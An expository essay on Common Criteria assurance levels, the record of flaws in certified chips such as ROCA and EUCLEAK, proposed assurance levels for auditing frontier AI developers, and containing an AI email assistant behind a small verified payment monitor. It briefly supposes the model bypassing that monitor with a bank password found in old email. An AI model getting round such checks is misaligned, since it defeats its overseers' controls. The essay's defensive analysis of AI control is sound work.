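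During the mailing-list argument over Windows 2000, Shapiro wrote that EAL3 mostly shows that a vendor has a systematic quality process and uses it, but "to achieve EAL4 you actually need to have a design". The 2022 text is stricter and requires a basic design at EAL2. EAL4 is still the first level at which evaluators see source code. The vendor supplies the code for all the security functions, and the evaluators examine part of it. According to the standard, EAL4 is also the highest level a vendor can probably afford to reach with an existing product. Vendors aiming higher usually have to design the product for that level from the start.

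A vendor can also augment a level by adding a component from a family that the level leaves out or by replacing a component with a stronger one. People mark this with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". The vendor has to justify the change and may not take anything away from the level.

A buyer can learn little from the plus sign alone. It may mean that evaluators also checked how the vendor handles reported flaws, a common addition and the one the file eraser had at EAL2. Or it may mean that they attacked the product with the strength normally required at EAL6, which is a much bigger commitment.

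### A high level for a simple product

Suppose two vendors sell add-ons for the invoice-paying assistant. The first sells a program that displays "This assistant can make mistakes" at the start of each session. Its security target requires only that the sentence appear before the user can type. A formal model of that policy takes one line and the code fits on a page, so the vendor could reach EAL6 far more easily than the maker of an operating system could. The second vendor sells the payment program with the supplier list and the daily limit, and has it evaluated only to EAL2.

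The second program's certificate has a lower assurance level but is worth much more to a company that buys the program. The company can be moderately sure that its money will not go to a stranger, whereas with the first program it can be very sure only that it will see a warning.

The Common Criteria describe EAL7 as practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". Some data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, have reached EAL7, while Windows 2000, with its accounts, permissions and logs, received EAL4. A buyer can't tell which product they need by comparing the two levels. If two products have the same security target, however, the one with the higher level was examined more closely.

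Vendors can also lower the cost of a deep evaluation by narrowing its scope. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit of the US scheme for Congress, found that the cost of an evaluation depended on its scope as well as its level. If evaluators found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could withdraw that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

### Time and cost

Most published figures on evaluation times are old, and few separate the assurance levels. GAO reported in March 2006 that, according to laboratory officials, vendors needed about six months on average to complete the documents before testing could begin. The following month, Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) quoted Daniel Kent, an engineering director at Cisco, as saying that the whole process commonly took 10 to 18 months and should ideally take no more than six.

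In October 2007, Jackson reported in *The Common Criteria* on a study by Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security company. Smith cited findings that a typical evaluation could take two years and cost $250,000. He also wrote that a product could take twice as long to develop if its vendor aimed for EAL4 rather than EAL2. By 2019, the people interviewed for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* described an average cycle of one year.

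The apparent improvement may not be real, because vendors and laboratories measured different periods. Vendors told GAO's auditors that they counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate. Laboratories counted from the day they signed a contract to the day they finished testing, which leaves out most of the paperwork.

US officials said that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and one laboratory had found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had examined. But the scheme had never collected data on its effectiveness, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors, so nobody could say whether evaluation at a more expensive level meant a product had fewer flaws. Many vendors seem to have decided that evaluation was too expensive. In Smith's sample of 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005, only 30% of vendors had more than one product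 evaluated.

### Why the US scheme gave up levels

The US scheme stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, a supplier's guide for buyers. The scheme now evaluates products against approved protection profiles, which specify both the requirements and the tests.

According to Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*, officials had concluded that the levels were too subjective because two laboratories could examine the same product and reach vastly different results, depending on what they chose to measure. The resulting approvals were also hard for buyers to apply.

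Interviews in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* explain how this happened. Someone who oversaw laboratories said that without design evidence, an overseer could not tell whether a vendor was right to claim that its product protected some information. A policymaker said that reviewing source code was expensive for laboratories and risky for vendors, who feared for their trade secrets. It also gave officials little confidence, because they had "no sense of consistency" between reviews. They hoped that fixed tests would replace much of the paperwork and cut evaluations from years to months. In a brochure, NIAP (2023) promises buyers more precise evaluations and quicker access to commercial products.

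Exact conformance enforces the new approach by limiting evaluators to what the profile requires. The rules for exact conformance, edited by the US scheme, date from May 2017 and appear in Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021). The 2022 edition of the standard incorporated them. A vendor that claims exact conformance cannot augment an assurance level, so it cannot pay for a deeper examination that counts towards its certificate.

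A blogger at the evaluation company atsec, who had worked in IT security for 30 years, objected to this direction early on. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) called an evaluation reduced to a checklist worthless and "the ultimate victory of form over contents". Evaluation companies sell expert judgement, so they have an interest in the matter, and "worthless" goes too far, since a checklist can catch a vendor that left out encryption. The objection is still a good one, because two laboratories that run the same tests will agree even when both miss the same flaw. Fixed tests make laboratories' detection rates more uniform, but not necessarily higher.

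Fixed tests also leave open which parts of a product the laboratory tests. *The National Information Assurance Partnership’s Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), by the DoD Office of Inspector General, found that vendors and laboratories together chose which features to evaluate. If a network device also provided remote access to a private network, they could have one use tested and not the other. The public list of certified products did not clearly show which features the laboratory had left out. A policy the scheme revised in February 2025 addresses part of this problem. According to atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, the profile must now include a product's core functionality, meaning "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed".

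### Formal models and the shipped code

Only EAL6 and EAL7 require mathematics, and they require it for the specification and the design. At EAL7 the vendor must formally model selected security policies and specify the interfaces, then show that the formal high-level design corresponds to that specification. Neither level requires a proof that the shipped code implements the design, although some researchers have produced such proofs for particular programs.

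The payment program shows the difference. Let L be the list of suppliers' accounts and t the total paid so far today, in euros. The policy is that every payment goes to an account in L and that t never exceeds 5,000. In the design, when the program receives a request to pay a positive amount a to an account x, it checks whether x is in L and t + a ≤ 5,000. If both are true, it makes the payment and replaces t with t + a. Otherwise, it refuses.

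The proof that this design keeps to the daily limit is short. At the start of the day, t is 0. If t is at most 5,000 before a request, it is still at most 5,000 afterwards, because a refusal leaves it unchanged and an approval changes it to t + a only after the program has checked that t + a is at most 5,000. So t is at most 5,000 after every request.

Now suppose a programmer speeds up the shipped version by letting it handle two requests at once. The company has already paid 3,000 euros today, and the model sends two requests for 1,500 each. Both copies of the check read t as 3,000, calculate 4,500, and approve, which brings the day's total to 6,000 euros. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a design that handles one request at a time, and the code no longer follows that design.

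Evaluators at EAL7 might well catch this error. They have a full mapping from the design to the code, they repeat every test, and they attack the product with the skill of a strong attacker. But they rely on reading, testing and judgement to check that the code matches the design, and these give assurance, not a guarantee. A buyer of an EAL7 product therefore has a proof about the design and very good evidence about the code. The proof covers only the policies that somebody chose to model.

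### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits but does not conduct them (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

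| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements | Part of the system's internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Adds tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and hardware checks |
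| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards |
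| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered hardware supplies | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume large investments that begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Kahn notes that AAL-1 resembles the outside testing that AI companies already commission.

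An EAL records how closely evaluators examined one version of a product. Despite its similar name, an AAL records how confident auditors are in their findings about a company, including the models it uses only internally, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Auditors could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, whereas a product that fails a Common Criteria evaluation gets no certificate.

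The two scales also differ in whom the examiners must guard against. As the EAL rises, evaluators test the product against stronger attackers, but even at EAL7 they work largely from documents the vendor wrote. On the AI scale, the possible opponent is the company itself. Auditors at AAL-1 take most of its statements at face value. At AAL-2 they gather their own evidence but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they look for concealment but assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, like inspectors under an arms control treaty, they assume that a determined company with ample resources will exploit every chance to cheat.

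Moving up the AI scale therefore helps most with the evaluator premise, because auditors depend less and less on the company's word. It also helps with the conditions premise. From AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, and at AAL-3 they can detect changes to the deployed model through continuous monitoring. The scale does not set requirements, but a company that set itself a trivial standard would struggle to get a good report, because auditors would also compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice.

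The scale is less useful for judging how the model will behave. Even for AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques, the methods for making models behave as intended, among the remaining uncertainties. Auditors with a complete record of how a company built and modified its model might still not know how it will behave.

### What it means to inspect a trained model's design

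At EAL4 an evaluator can trace a requirement, such as paying only listed suppliers, through the interface specification and the modular design to the code that checks the list. At each stage the evaluator can see how the vendor implemented the previous one.

A trained model has no such path. The developer may have written a specification of how the model should behave, but it doesn't describe how the weights produce that behaviour. The weights are the implementation, but a training program adjusted them until the model's outputs scored well, without a design to follow.

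Developers can completely document a network's structure, meaning the number of layers and the connections between them, and evaluators could inspect it. But the same structure can produce a model that summarises contracts fairly or one that misleads its readers, depending on the training, so the documentation does not help an evaluator tell them apart.

They could also inspect how the developer trained the model, by reading the training code, sampling the data and checking who approved what. Auditors at AAL-3 would do this, and it might reveal, for instance, that somebody planted false examples in the data. Under the Common Criteria, though, much of this work would belong to life-cycle support rather than to design. Evidence of a careful process makes a good result more likely, but it does not establish what the model learned.

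Evaluators could also attempt something more ambitious and reconstruct a design from the finished weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do, and AAL-3 includes such research. Conventional laboratories sometimes do something similar. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, they usually start after the vendor has finished the product, and some write missing evidence on the vendor's behalf. In those cases, an engineer at the vendor can explain what the code is for. But the developer of a trained model often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, and would have to investigate as the evaluators do.

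Without a design, evaluators have to rely on tests. The lack of a design also weakens the search for vulnerabilities, because from EAL2 upwards evaluators use the design documents to decide where to attack. On a strict reading of the Common Criteria, a trained model by itself could reach only EAL1, which the Common Criteria recommend where "the threats to security are not viewed as serious".

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria introduced multi-assurance evaluation, which lets evaluators examine different parts of one product to different depths. They could evaluate the assistant's small payment and mail programs at EAL5 and its model at EAL1. A buyer would then have good evidence that the assistant can't pay out more than 5,000 euros in a day. The buyer's only evidence that it summarizes contracts fairly would be the results of whatever tests the evaluators ran.

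## The record of flaws in certified products

Flaws found after certification can show how much the evaluators missed, whatever the level of the evaluation. Researchers have found serious flaws in many certified products, including some that passed at the highest levels. Such a flaw counts against the product premise if it lies inside the target of evaluation and breaks a requirement that the evaluators had to check. If the vendor left the flawed part outside that target, the evaluators may have made no mistakes.

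### A count of known vulnerabilities

The largest count comes from *sec-certs*, by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) at Masaryk University in Brno. They collected the records of every product on the official Common Criteria website, 1,631 with active certificates and 3,725 with archived ones. They then wrote a program to look for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of publicly known security flaws. Each entry describes one flaw and names the product versions that have it.

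Certificates do not use the database's product names, so the program had to compare titles. It accepted a match only if the vendor and version number agreed and the names were very similar. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

The program linked 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability. Together, these certificates had 3,114 vulnerabilities. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. In most of these cases the flaw was presumably there during the evaluation, and the evaluators either missed it or had no reason to look at that part of the product.

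The other 41% were public before certification. That may not be as bad as it looks, because a vendor could have fixed a known flaw without changing the version number that the program compared, or the flaw could have been outside the boundary. Outsiders usually can't tell, because vendors and schemes rarely publish which fixes a certified version contains.

The most common weaknesses in certified products were ordinary programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or failing to check input. Janovsky and colleagues found that the eight most common weaknesses on a list for open-source software were all among the 15 most common in certified products. Certified products seem to fail in the same ways as other software, although this comparison does not show whether they fail as often.

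### Higher levels and fewer flaws

If deeper evaluation finds more flaws, products with a higher EAL should have fewer left. Janovsky and colleagues tested this by calculating how the overall level, and several of the requirements that make it up, correlated with the number of vulnerabilities disclosed while a certificate was valid and with their average severity on a standard scale. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 (products with a higher level always have fewer vulnerabilities) through 0 (no link) to +1 (they always have more).

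| Level or requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for weaknesses (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Evaluators' own tests (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Interface specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Version control (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
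| Handling of reported flaws (ALC_FLR) | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities is close to zero and could easily be due to chance. The correlation with severity is moderate, at −0.28, and very unlikely to be due to chance. Its square is about 0.08, so EAL accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in severity ranks. Janovsky and colleagues suggest that stricter requirements may prevent catastrophic bugs. Another possible explanation is that vendors tend to seek high levels for small, specialised products, whose flaws may be less severe for reasons unrelated to evaluation.

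The last row of the table shows that products whose vendors had committed to a procedure for handling reported flaws had slightly more known vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested only for negative correlations, so they reported nothing here, but a test for a positive correlation would have met their threshold for significance. A likely explanation is that vendors with good procedures publish more of their flaws. If so, the database partly measures how open vendors are.

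### What the count leaves out

The program found a matching product record for only 684 certificates, about 13% of the total. A certificate without a match counts as having no vulnerabilities, so the true share of flawed products must be higher than 7%. About half of the matched certificates had vulnerabilities, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, because a product is more likely to enter the database once somebody has reported a flaw in it.

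Missing matches also weaken the result on EAL. That calculation covered 2,927 certificates, more than four times as many as the program had matched. Most of them were counted as having zero flaws because the program found no record, whether or not the product had any. With so many of these zeros, the calculation could miss a real effect of deeper evaluation.

Smartcard makers seldom report flaws to the database, and the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the whole category, affecting 23 certificates. They therefore left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis. Evaluators do some of their deepest work on smartcards and similar chips, so the statistics largely miss the products that a defender of certification would most like to cite.

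The program also treated every part of a product as if it were inside the target of evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues argue, fairly, that this matches what users expect, but it means some of the flaws they counted are not failures of evaluation. They mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could reach the local network. A flaw in its network interface would appear in their count even though the evaluators had no reason to test for it.

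The biggest gap is that there was no control group of uncertified products. If 15% of certified products have a serious flaw, evaluation may have halved the rate from 30%, or the rate may already have been 15% when vendors submitted the products, and evaluation changed nothing. A count of flaws in certified products can't distinguish between these cases.

### Operating systems and databases

In an older and smaller study, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier checked operating systems and databases certified at EAL4+ against the same vulnerability database by hand. Some of the vendors had joined a maintenance programme, in which evaluators review later changes to a product without repeating the whole evaluation.

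In the programme, 22% of operating systems and 25% of databases had known vulnerabilities, compared with 85% of databases outside it. The programme's shares are far higher than the 7% in the Brno study, most likely because matching by hand misses fewer vulnerabilities and researchers and attackers look hard at operating systems and databases.

The 25% and 85% figures describe two groups of certified products, so comparing them can't show what certification does. Vendors who pay for maintenance may simply take more care, and the groups were probably small, since a chart in the paper lists only 13 databases at about that level. Kaluvuri and colleagues also don't claim that the flaws were in the certified configurations.

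Neither study can show why evaluators missed a particular flaw. That requires looking at individual cases, and even then some of the answer is guesswork, because laboratories keep their methods and detailed results confidential.

### ROCA

An RSA key pair, used for encryption and digital signatures, is generated from two large secret prime numbers, whose product is part of the public key. Publishing the product is safe as long as recovering the primes from it takes an impractical amount of computing, which requires the primes to be close to random.

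Finding random primes is slow on a small chip, so the German chipmaker Infineon gave its cryptographic library a faster method, called "Fast Prime", which produced only primes with a particular mathematical structure. This narrowed the possibilities so much that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. The researchers who discovered the attack named it ROCA. According to *Public disclosure*, a notice from CRoCS, the Masaryk University group involved, the flaw had been in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. It affected every RSA key that such a chip generated, and an attacker did not need physical access to the chip. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw.

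The flawed function was part of what the evaluators examined. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that the German agency BSI had certified it as part of the library. Infineon had used the method for several years, after what it called thorough reviews, and said that no mathematical weakness was known and that none came to light during certification.

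The researchers who found the flaw generated a large number of keys on smartcards, exported them, and noticed a statistical pattern that should not have been there. They had no access to the source code and did not take a chip apart. A laboratory with the same cards could have found the pattern too. None did, most plausibly because evaluators test for attacks they know of, and nobody had published one against primes of this kind. Evaluators could have confirmed that the numbers were prime, and that the chip did not leak them, without checking how many different primes the method could produce.

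### EUCLEAK

The flaw known as EUCLEAK was in the same company's library, but in the part that makes ECDSA signatures. ECDSA is a widely used signature method that relies on two secrets, a permanent private key d and a number k that the chip chooses afresh for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = h + r × d,

where h is a digest of the message and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed large number. Everybody can see r, s and h. Without k, they are not enough to calculate d. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d and then sign as the owner.

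*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that Infineon's chips leaked k through timing. Making a signature involves calculating the inverse of k, and the time the library took to do this depended on the number it was processing. Roche measured those variations in the chip's electromagnetic emissions, using a probe held close to the chip. The library disguised k before this step, but too weakly to prevent the attack. Roche recovered keys from a smartcard and from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in.

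In the roughly 14 years that the flaw existed, chips with the vulnerable library passed about 80 evaluations in which laboratories searched for weaknesses at one of the two highest grades. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of exposing the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. So either the chance per evaluation was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent, and probably both. The Brno researchers note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations, and staff who have already accepted a piece of code have little reason to doubt it the next time.

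Laboratories at this level can read the source code, which Roche could not, so lack of access does not explain the mistake. Experts thought the method was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 paper by Aldaya, García and Brumley, who observed that the algorithm's steps depend on its input but knew of no attack on it, and so considered it safe in that setting. An evaluator who noticed the varying times and consulted the literature would have been reassured. This makes the mistake easier to forgive, but it also shows that even an evaluation at the top grade reflects what specialists knew at the time, and the certificate remains in force when they learn more.

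These chips are meant to be easy to examine. Roche describes the makers' rule as keeping the hardware, software and communication protocols simple. Giving an AI assistant a small separate program to make its payments follows the same idea. Such a program would be easier to get right than a signature library in one respect, because it does not have to keep a secret from someone holding the chip. Still, EUCLEAK is a reason not to assume that evaluators will find every flaw in a component just because it is small and they have its code.

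### Titan, TPM-Fail and Minerva

In 2021 Roche's company, NinjaLab, had published a similar attack on the Google Titan Security Key, a YubiKey rival that used a chip from the Dutch company NXP. This chip also leaked information about k through its emissions while signing. An attacker needed the device for about ten hours and then six hours for calculation.

The vulnerable NXP library had a German certificate from 2010, and several certified smartcards used it. Evaluators had examined it more than ten years before anyone published the attack, and there is no public account of why they missed the leak. The measurements took much more care than those for EUCLEAK, so the attack may have been beyond what a laboratory could try in 2010, in which case the evaluators' finding may have been correct for its time.

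That excuse is weaker for TPM-Fail, a flaw in several trusted platform modules (the chips that store a computer's keys). One of them, made by STMicroelectronics, had a French Common Criteria certificate from 2018 and approval under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The time it took to produce an ECDSA signature depended on k, the secret number generated for each signature, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could work out the private key.

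Specialists had known since 2001 that a few bits of k from each of several signatures are enough to reveal the key. A laboratory can check for this leak by timing many signatures and seeing whether the times vary with k. Either nobody did this for this chip, or the tests were too coarse to show the variation. The evaluators missed a known kind of weakness, which is a clearer failure of the product premise than missing a new kind of attack.

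Minerva is a group of timing flaws of the same type. One affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which was certified and used a separately certified library from the chipmaker Atmel. Here the public documents help explain what went wrong. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the library's security target described two sets of functions for this kind of cryptography, one secure and one fast, and the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The researchers who found the flaw think the card's developers used the fast functions by mistake.

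If they are right, the library did what its security target described, and its evaluators made no error. The mistake was in the card, whose evaluators did not notice which of the library's functions it called. Buyers could see two valid certificates and still have a card that leaked its key. A flaw in a certified component can also spread to every product built on it, as happened with ROCA.

Sometimes the flaw is in a part that evaluators never examined. Murdoch and colleagues describe the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant computer in which banks keep their cryptographic keys. It reached the highest level of FIPS 140 thanks to its protective mesh, sensors and core software. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how bank staff could use the keys. In 2001 a researcher showed that one person could use this software to extract keys that it was supposed to keep from any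 single employee. The evaluation was not wrong about the parts it covered, but the safety of the banks' keys also depended on this software.

### Devices "evaluated" without a certificate

When British banks introduced chip cards, they bought terminals, called PIN entry devices, on which customers type their PIN in shops. The cards did not encrypt the data that passed between card and terminal. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two popular models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, and found that a fraudster could tap that connection cheaply. The intercepted PIN and card details were enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card, which worked in cash machines abroad and in some in Britain.

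The protection profile for such devices required a terminal either to detect an added tapping device with high probability or to respond in a way that kept the PIN safe. The Ingenico terminal did neither, even though it had passed what its sellers called a Common Criteria evaluation. The devices had tamper sensors and sealed components, but Drimer and colleagues found that these mostly protected the banks' secrets rather than the cardholder's.

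The researchers asked who had approved the terminal and learned that no scheme had certified it. APACS, the banks' trade association, had approved it on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. GCHQ, the agency responsible for the British scheme, did not know about the device. Murdoch and colleagues explain that APACS called such devices "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". Few shopkeepers would have noticed the difference, but it meant no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work.

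This case is evidence that a laboratory licensed to do Common Criteria evaluations passed a product that plainly failed a written requirement, though strictly speaking it is not evidence about Common Criteria certificates. APACS would not withdraw its approval after the researchers published their findings. The secrecy also kept outsiders from learning whether the laboratory had misjudged the attack or had never tried it.

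### The case for the evaluators

Defenders of certification can fairly say that these cases are famous because they are unusual, and that several of the attacks are hard to carry out. For EUCLEAK, an attacker has to get the device, open it, and put a probe next to the chip. Roche spent two years on the project, with long breaks, and estimated that the basic equipment cost about €10,000. He advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because the devices still protect them against phishing, which is far more common than this kind of attack.

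For most users this is the right conclusion about the risk, but it does not excuse the evaluation. Secure chips are supposed to protect their secrets even when an attacker has physical possession of them, and the top grade requires them to withstand highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. Exploiting ROCA required no physical access to the chip.

Arguments that an attack costs too much can also go out of date quickly. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced EUCLEAK in two weeks, partly with equipment it built itself. The team had Roche's paper to follow, which would also be available to a criminal. For ROCA, one public estimate put the cost of breaking all 750,000 affected Estonian identity cards at €60 billion, or €80,000 per card. The cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2017) argued that the real cost was thousands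 of times lower.

Infineon corrected its library in response to EUCLEAK. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that BSI had issued new certificates for three Infineon trusted platform modules with updated software and was still analysing other products. Infineon had offered Roche a corrected chip to test, but he declined because he could not have verified the change properly without the source code. He left that to the evaluation laboratories, which have the code. This access is an advantage of certification over research by outsiders, although the same laboratories had missed the original flaw.

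New certificates do little for devices already in use, because owners usually cannot update the library on their chips. In a conference talk also called *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed corrected versions of the library for the newer chip families but knew of none for the oldest, which the YubiKey 5 uses. By then Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched its new devices to its own library.

The most important argument for the evaluators is that public databases leave out any weakness that a laboratory finds and the vendor repairs before the product goes on sale. The two or three fixes per evaluation that US officials reported to GAO would mostly go uncounted for this reason. Even the most productive laboratory would look bad in a study that counted only the flaws it missed. An industry group's 2011 paper on reforming the Common Criteria lists a structured review process for developing more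 secure products among the benefits, but does not measure how many flaws that process removed.

The vendor would have made some of the fixes anyway after its own testing, and others may have been trivial. We can conclude from the argument that the public record of flaws understates what evaluators achieve, but not by how much.

### What would show that certification lowers risk

The easiest improvement would be for certification schemes to publish how many flaws each evaluation found, how severe they were, and whether the vendor already knew about them. This would give evaluators credit for work that outsiders can't see now, though it would not show how many flaws remained.

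Researchers could measure how many flaws laboratories detect by planting flaws in products and submitting them to laboratories that do not know which products are part of the test. If a laboratory found 12 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, although with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Such a test could also compare assurance levels fairly if laboratories examined the same product at EAL2 and at EAL4. However, researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about. A test in 2015 could have included a chip with a known type of timing leak, as in TPM-Fail, but probably not the weakness behind EUCLEAK.

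Comparing certified products with uncertified rivals would be closer to what a buyer wants to know, but the results can easily mislead. Vendors who seek certificates may be more careful to begin with, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Certified products also often guard valuable secrets and so attract more researchers, which could make certification look less effective than it is. Certification can even help those researchers find flaws, as when the people who discovered the Titan and Minerva flaws used public certification reports to identify other products that were likely to have them.

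A randomised trial would avoid both errors. Researchers would recruit vendors willing to have a product evaluated and randomly choose which products a laboratory evaluates now and which it evaluates later. Once the first group's evaluations and repairs were complete, an independent team would spend the same number of days attacking each product, without knowing which group it was in. Any difference between the groups in the number of serious flaws could then be attributed to evaluation, including the repairs it prompted.

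The trial would have to be large. If 30% of the unevaluated products and 15% of the evaluated ones had a serious flaw, and the team found every flaw, researchers would need about 240 products for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the team found only half of the flaws in each group, they would need more than 550.

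## What an architectural pattern can guarantee

Laboratories have missed flaws even in chips whose makers deliberately kept them simple, so nobody should expect evaluators to find every fault in an AI system. Those who favour certifying architecture argue that evaluators may not need to, because if a small component controls everything a large one can do to the outside world, they can examine the small one thoroughly and leave the large one unexamined.

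Size matters because larger programs tend to have more bugs. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, 10 million lines contain 10,000 to 30,000 bugs, while a 300-line payment program contains fewer than one on average. An engineer can read 300 lines in a morning and may be able to prove things about them, but nobody can do either with a trained model.

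### Three ways to contain a component

A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempted action against a policy before the action takes effect. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) lists Anderson's three requirements: the system must always invoke the monitor, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify. The Orange Book later set much the same requirements for class B3 systems.

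The email assistant's payment program is a reference monitor for payments. It is always invoked if there is no other route to the bank, tamper-proof if the model cannot change the program, the supplier list or the daily limit, and small enough to verify if evaluators can check all of its code. All three conditions must hold. For example, if the model can find the bank password in an old email, it could bypass even a flawless payment program.

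The system must also keep the model and the payment program apart. A separation kernel is an operating system core that does only this job. It divides one computer into compartments that can exchange data only through channels the system's designer has set up. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) recounts that the NSA once endorsed a protection profile for such kernels but dropped it after concluding in 2010 that validating them on complex commodity hardware was infeasible.

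Aviation engineers use a third arrangement, run-time assurance. A simple monitor watches a complex function and the state of the aircraft, and switches control to a safe function when it detects a violation. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) gives automatic ground-collision avoidance as an existing example and notes that engineers increasingly recommend the arrangement for complex functions they do not trust. The safe function need not do everything the complex one does. For example, pulling up saves the aircraft but does not complete its mission. In the email assistant, the safe function could hold the payment and pass the invoice to a clerk. This works because a late payment usually does little harm, but some systems have no such safe state to fall back on.

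### seL4

The best evidence that people can build a trustworthy small component is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system kernel without any function that could run outside it). Researchers in Australia completed its central proof, of functional correctness, in July 2009. Klein (2009) defined functional correctness as the implementation always strictly following a high-level specification of how the kernel behaves.

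According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line it covered. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including inventing new tools, and Heiser puts the correctness proof alone at 11 person-years.

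Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof work began in earnest, and the proof work found another 144. More testing would have found some of these, but that is unlikely to account for the whole nine-to-one difference. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, also used an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6 to estimate that a conventional evaluation would cost $8.7 million. That evaluation would have given less assurance than the proof.

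Later proofs covered the specification itself. They showed that if the designer sets up the system correctly, a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data without permission, block its access to resources or learn its secrets. On some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the binary that runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* points out that these proofs go further than EAL7 requires. The foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, which is remarkable compared with the record of certified products. The foundation promotes the kernel, but the kernel's code and proofs are public.

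The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware has to work as its makers describe. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, must be absent or work correctly. The proof about secrets does not cover timing, so one program might still infer another's secrets from how long operations take. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests of x86 and Arm processors that could not clear some of their internal state, so certain timing leaks could not be closed. The proofs also cover only configurations that use a single processor core.

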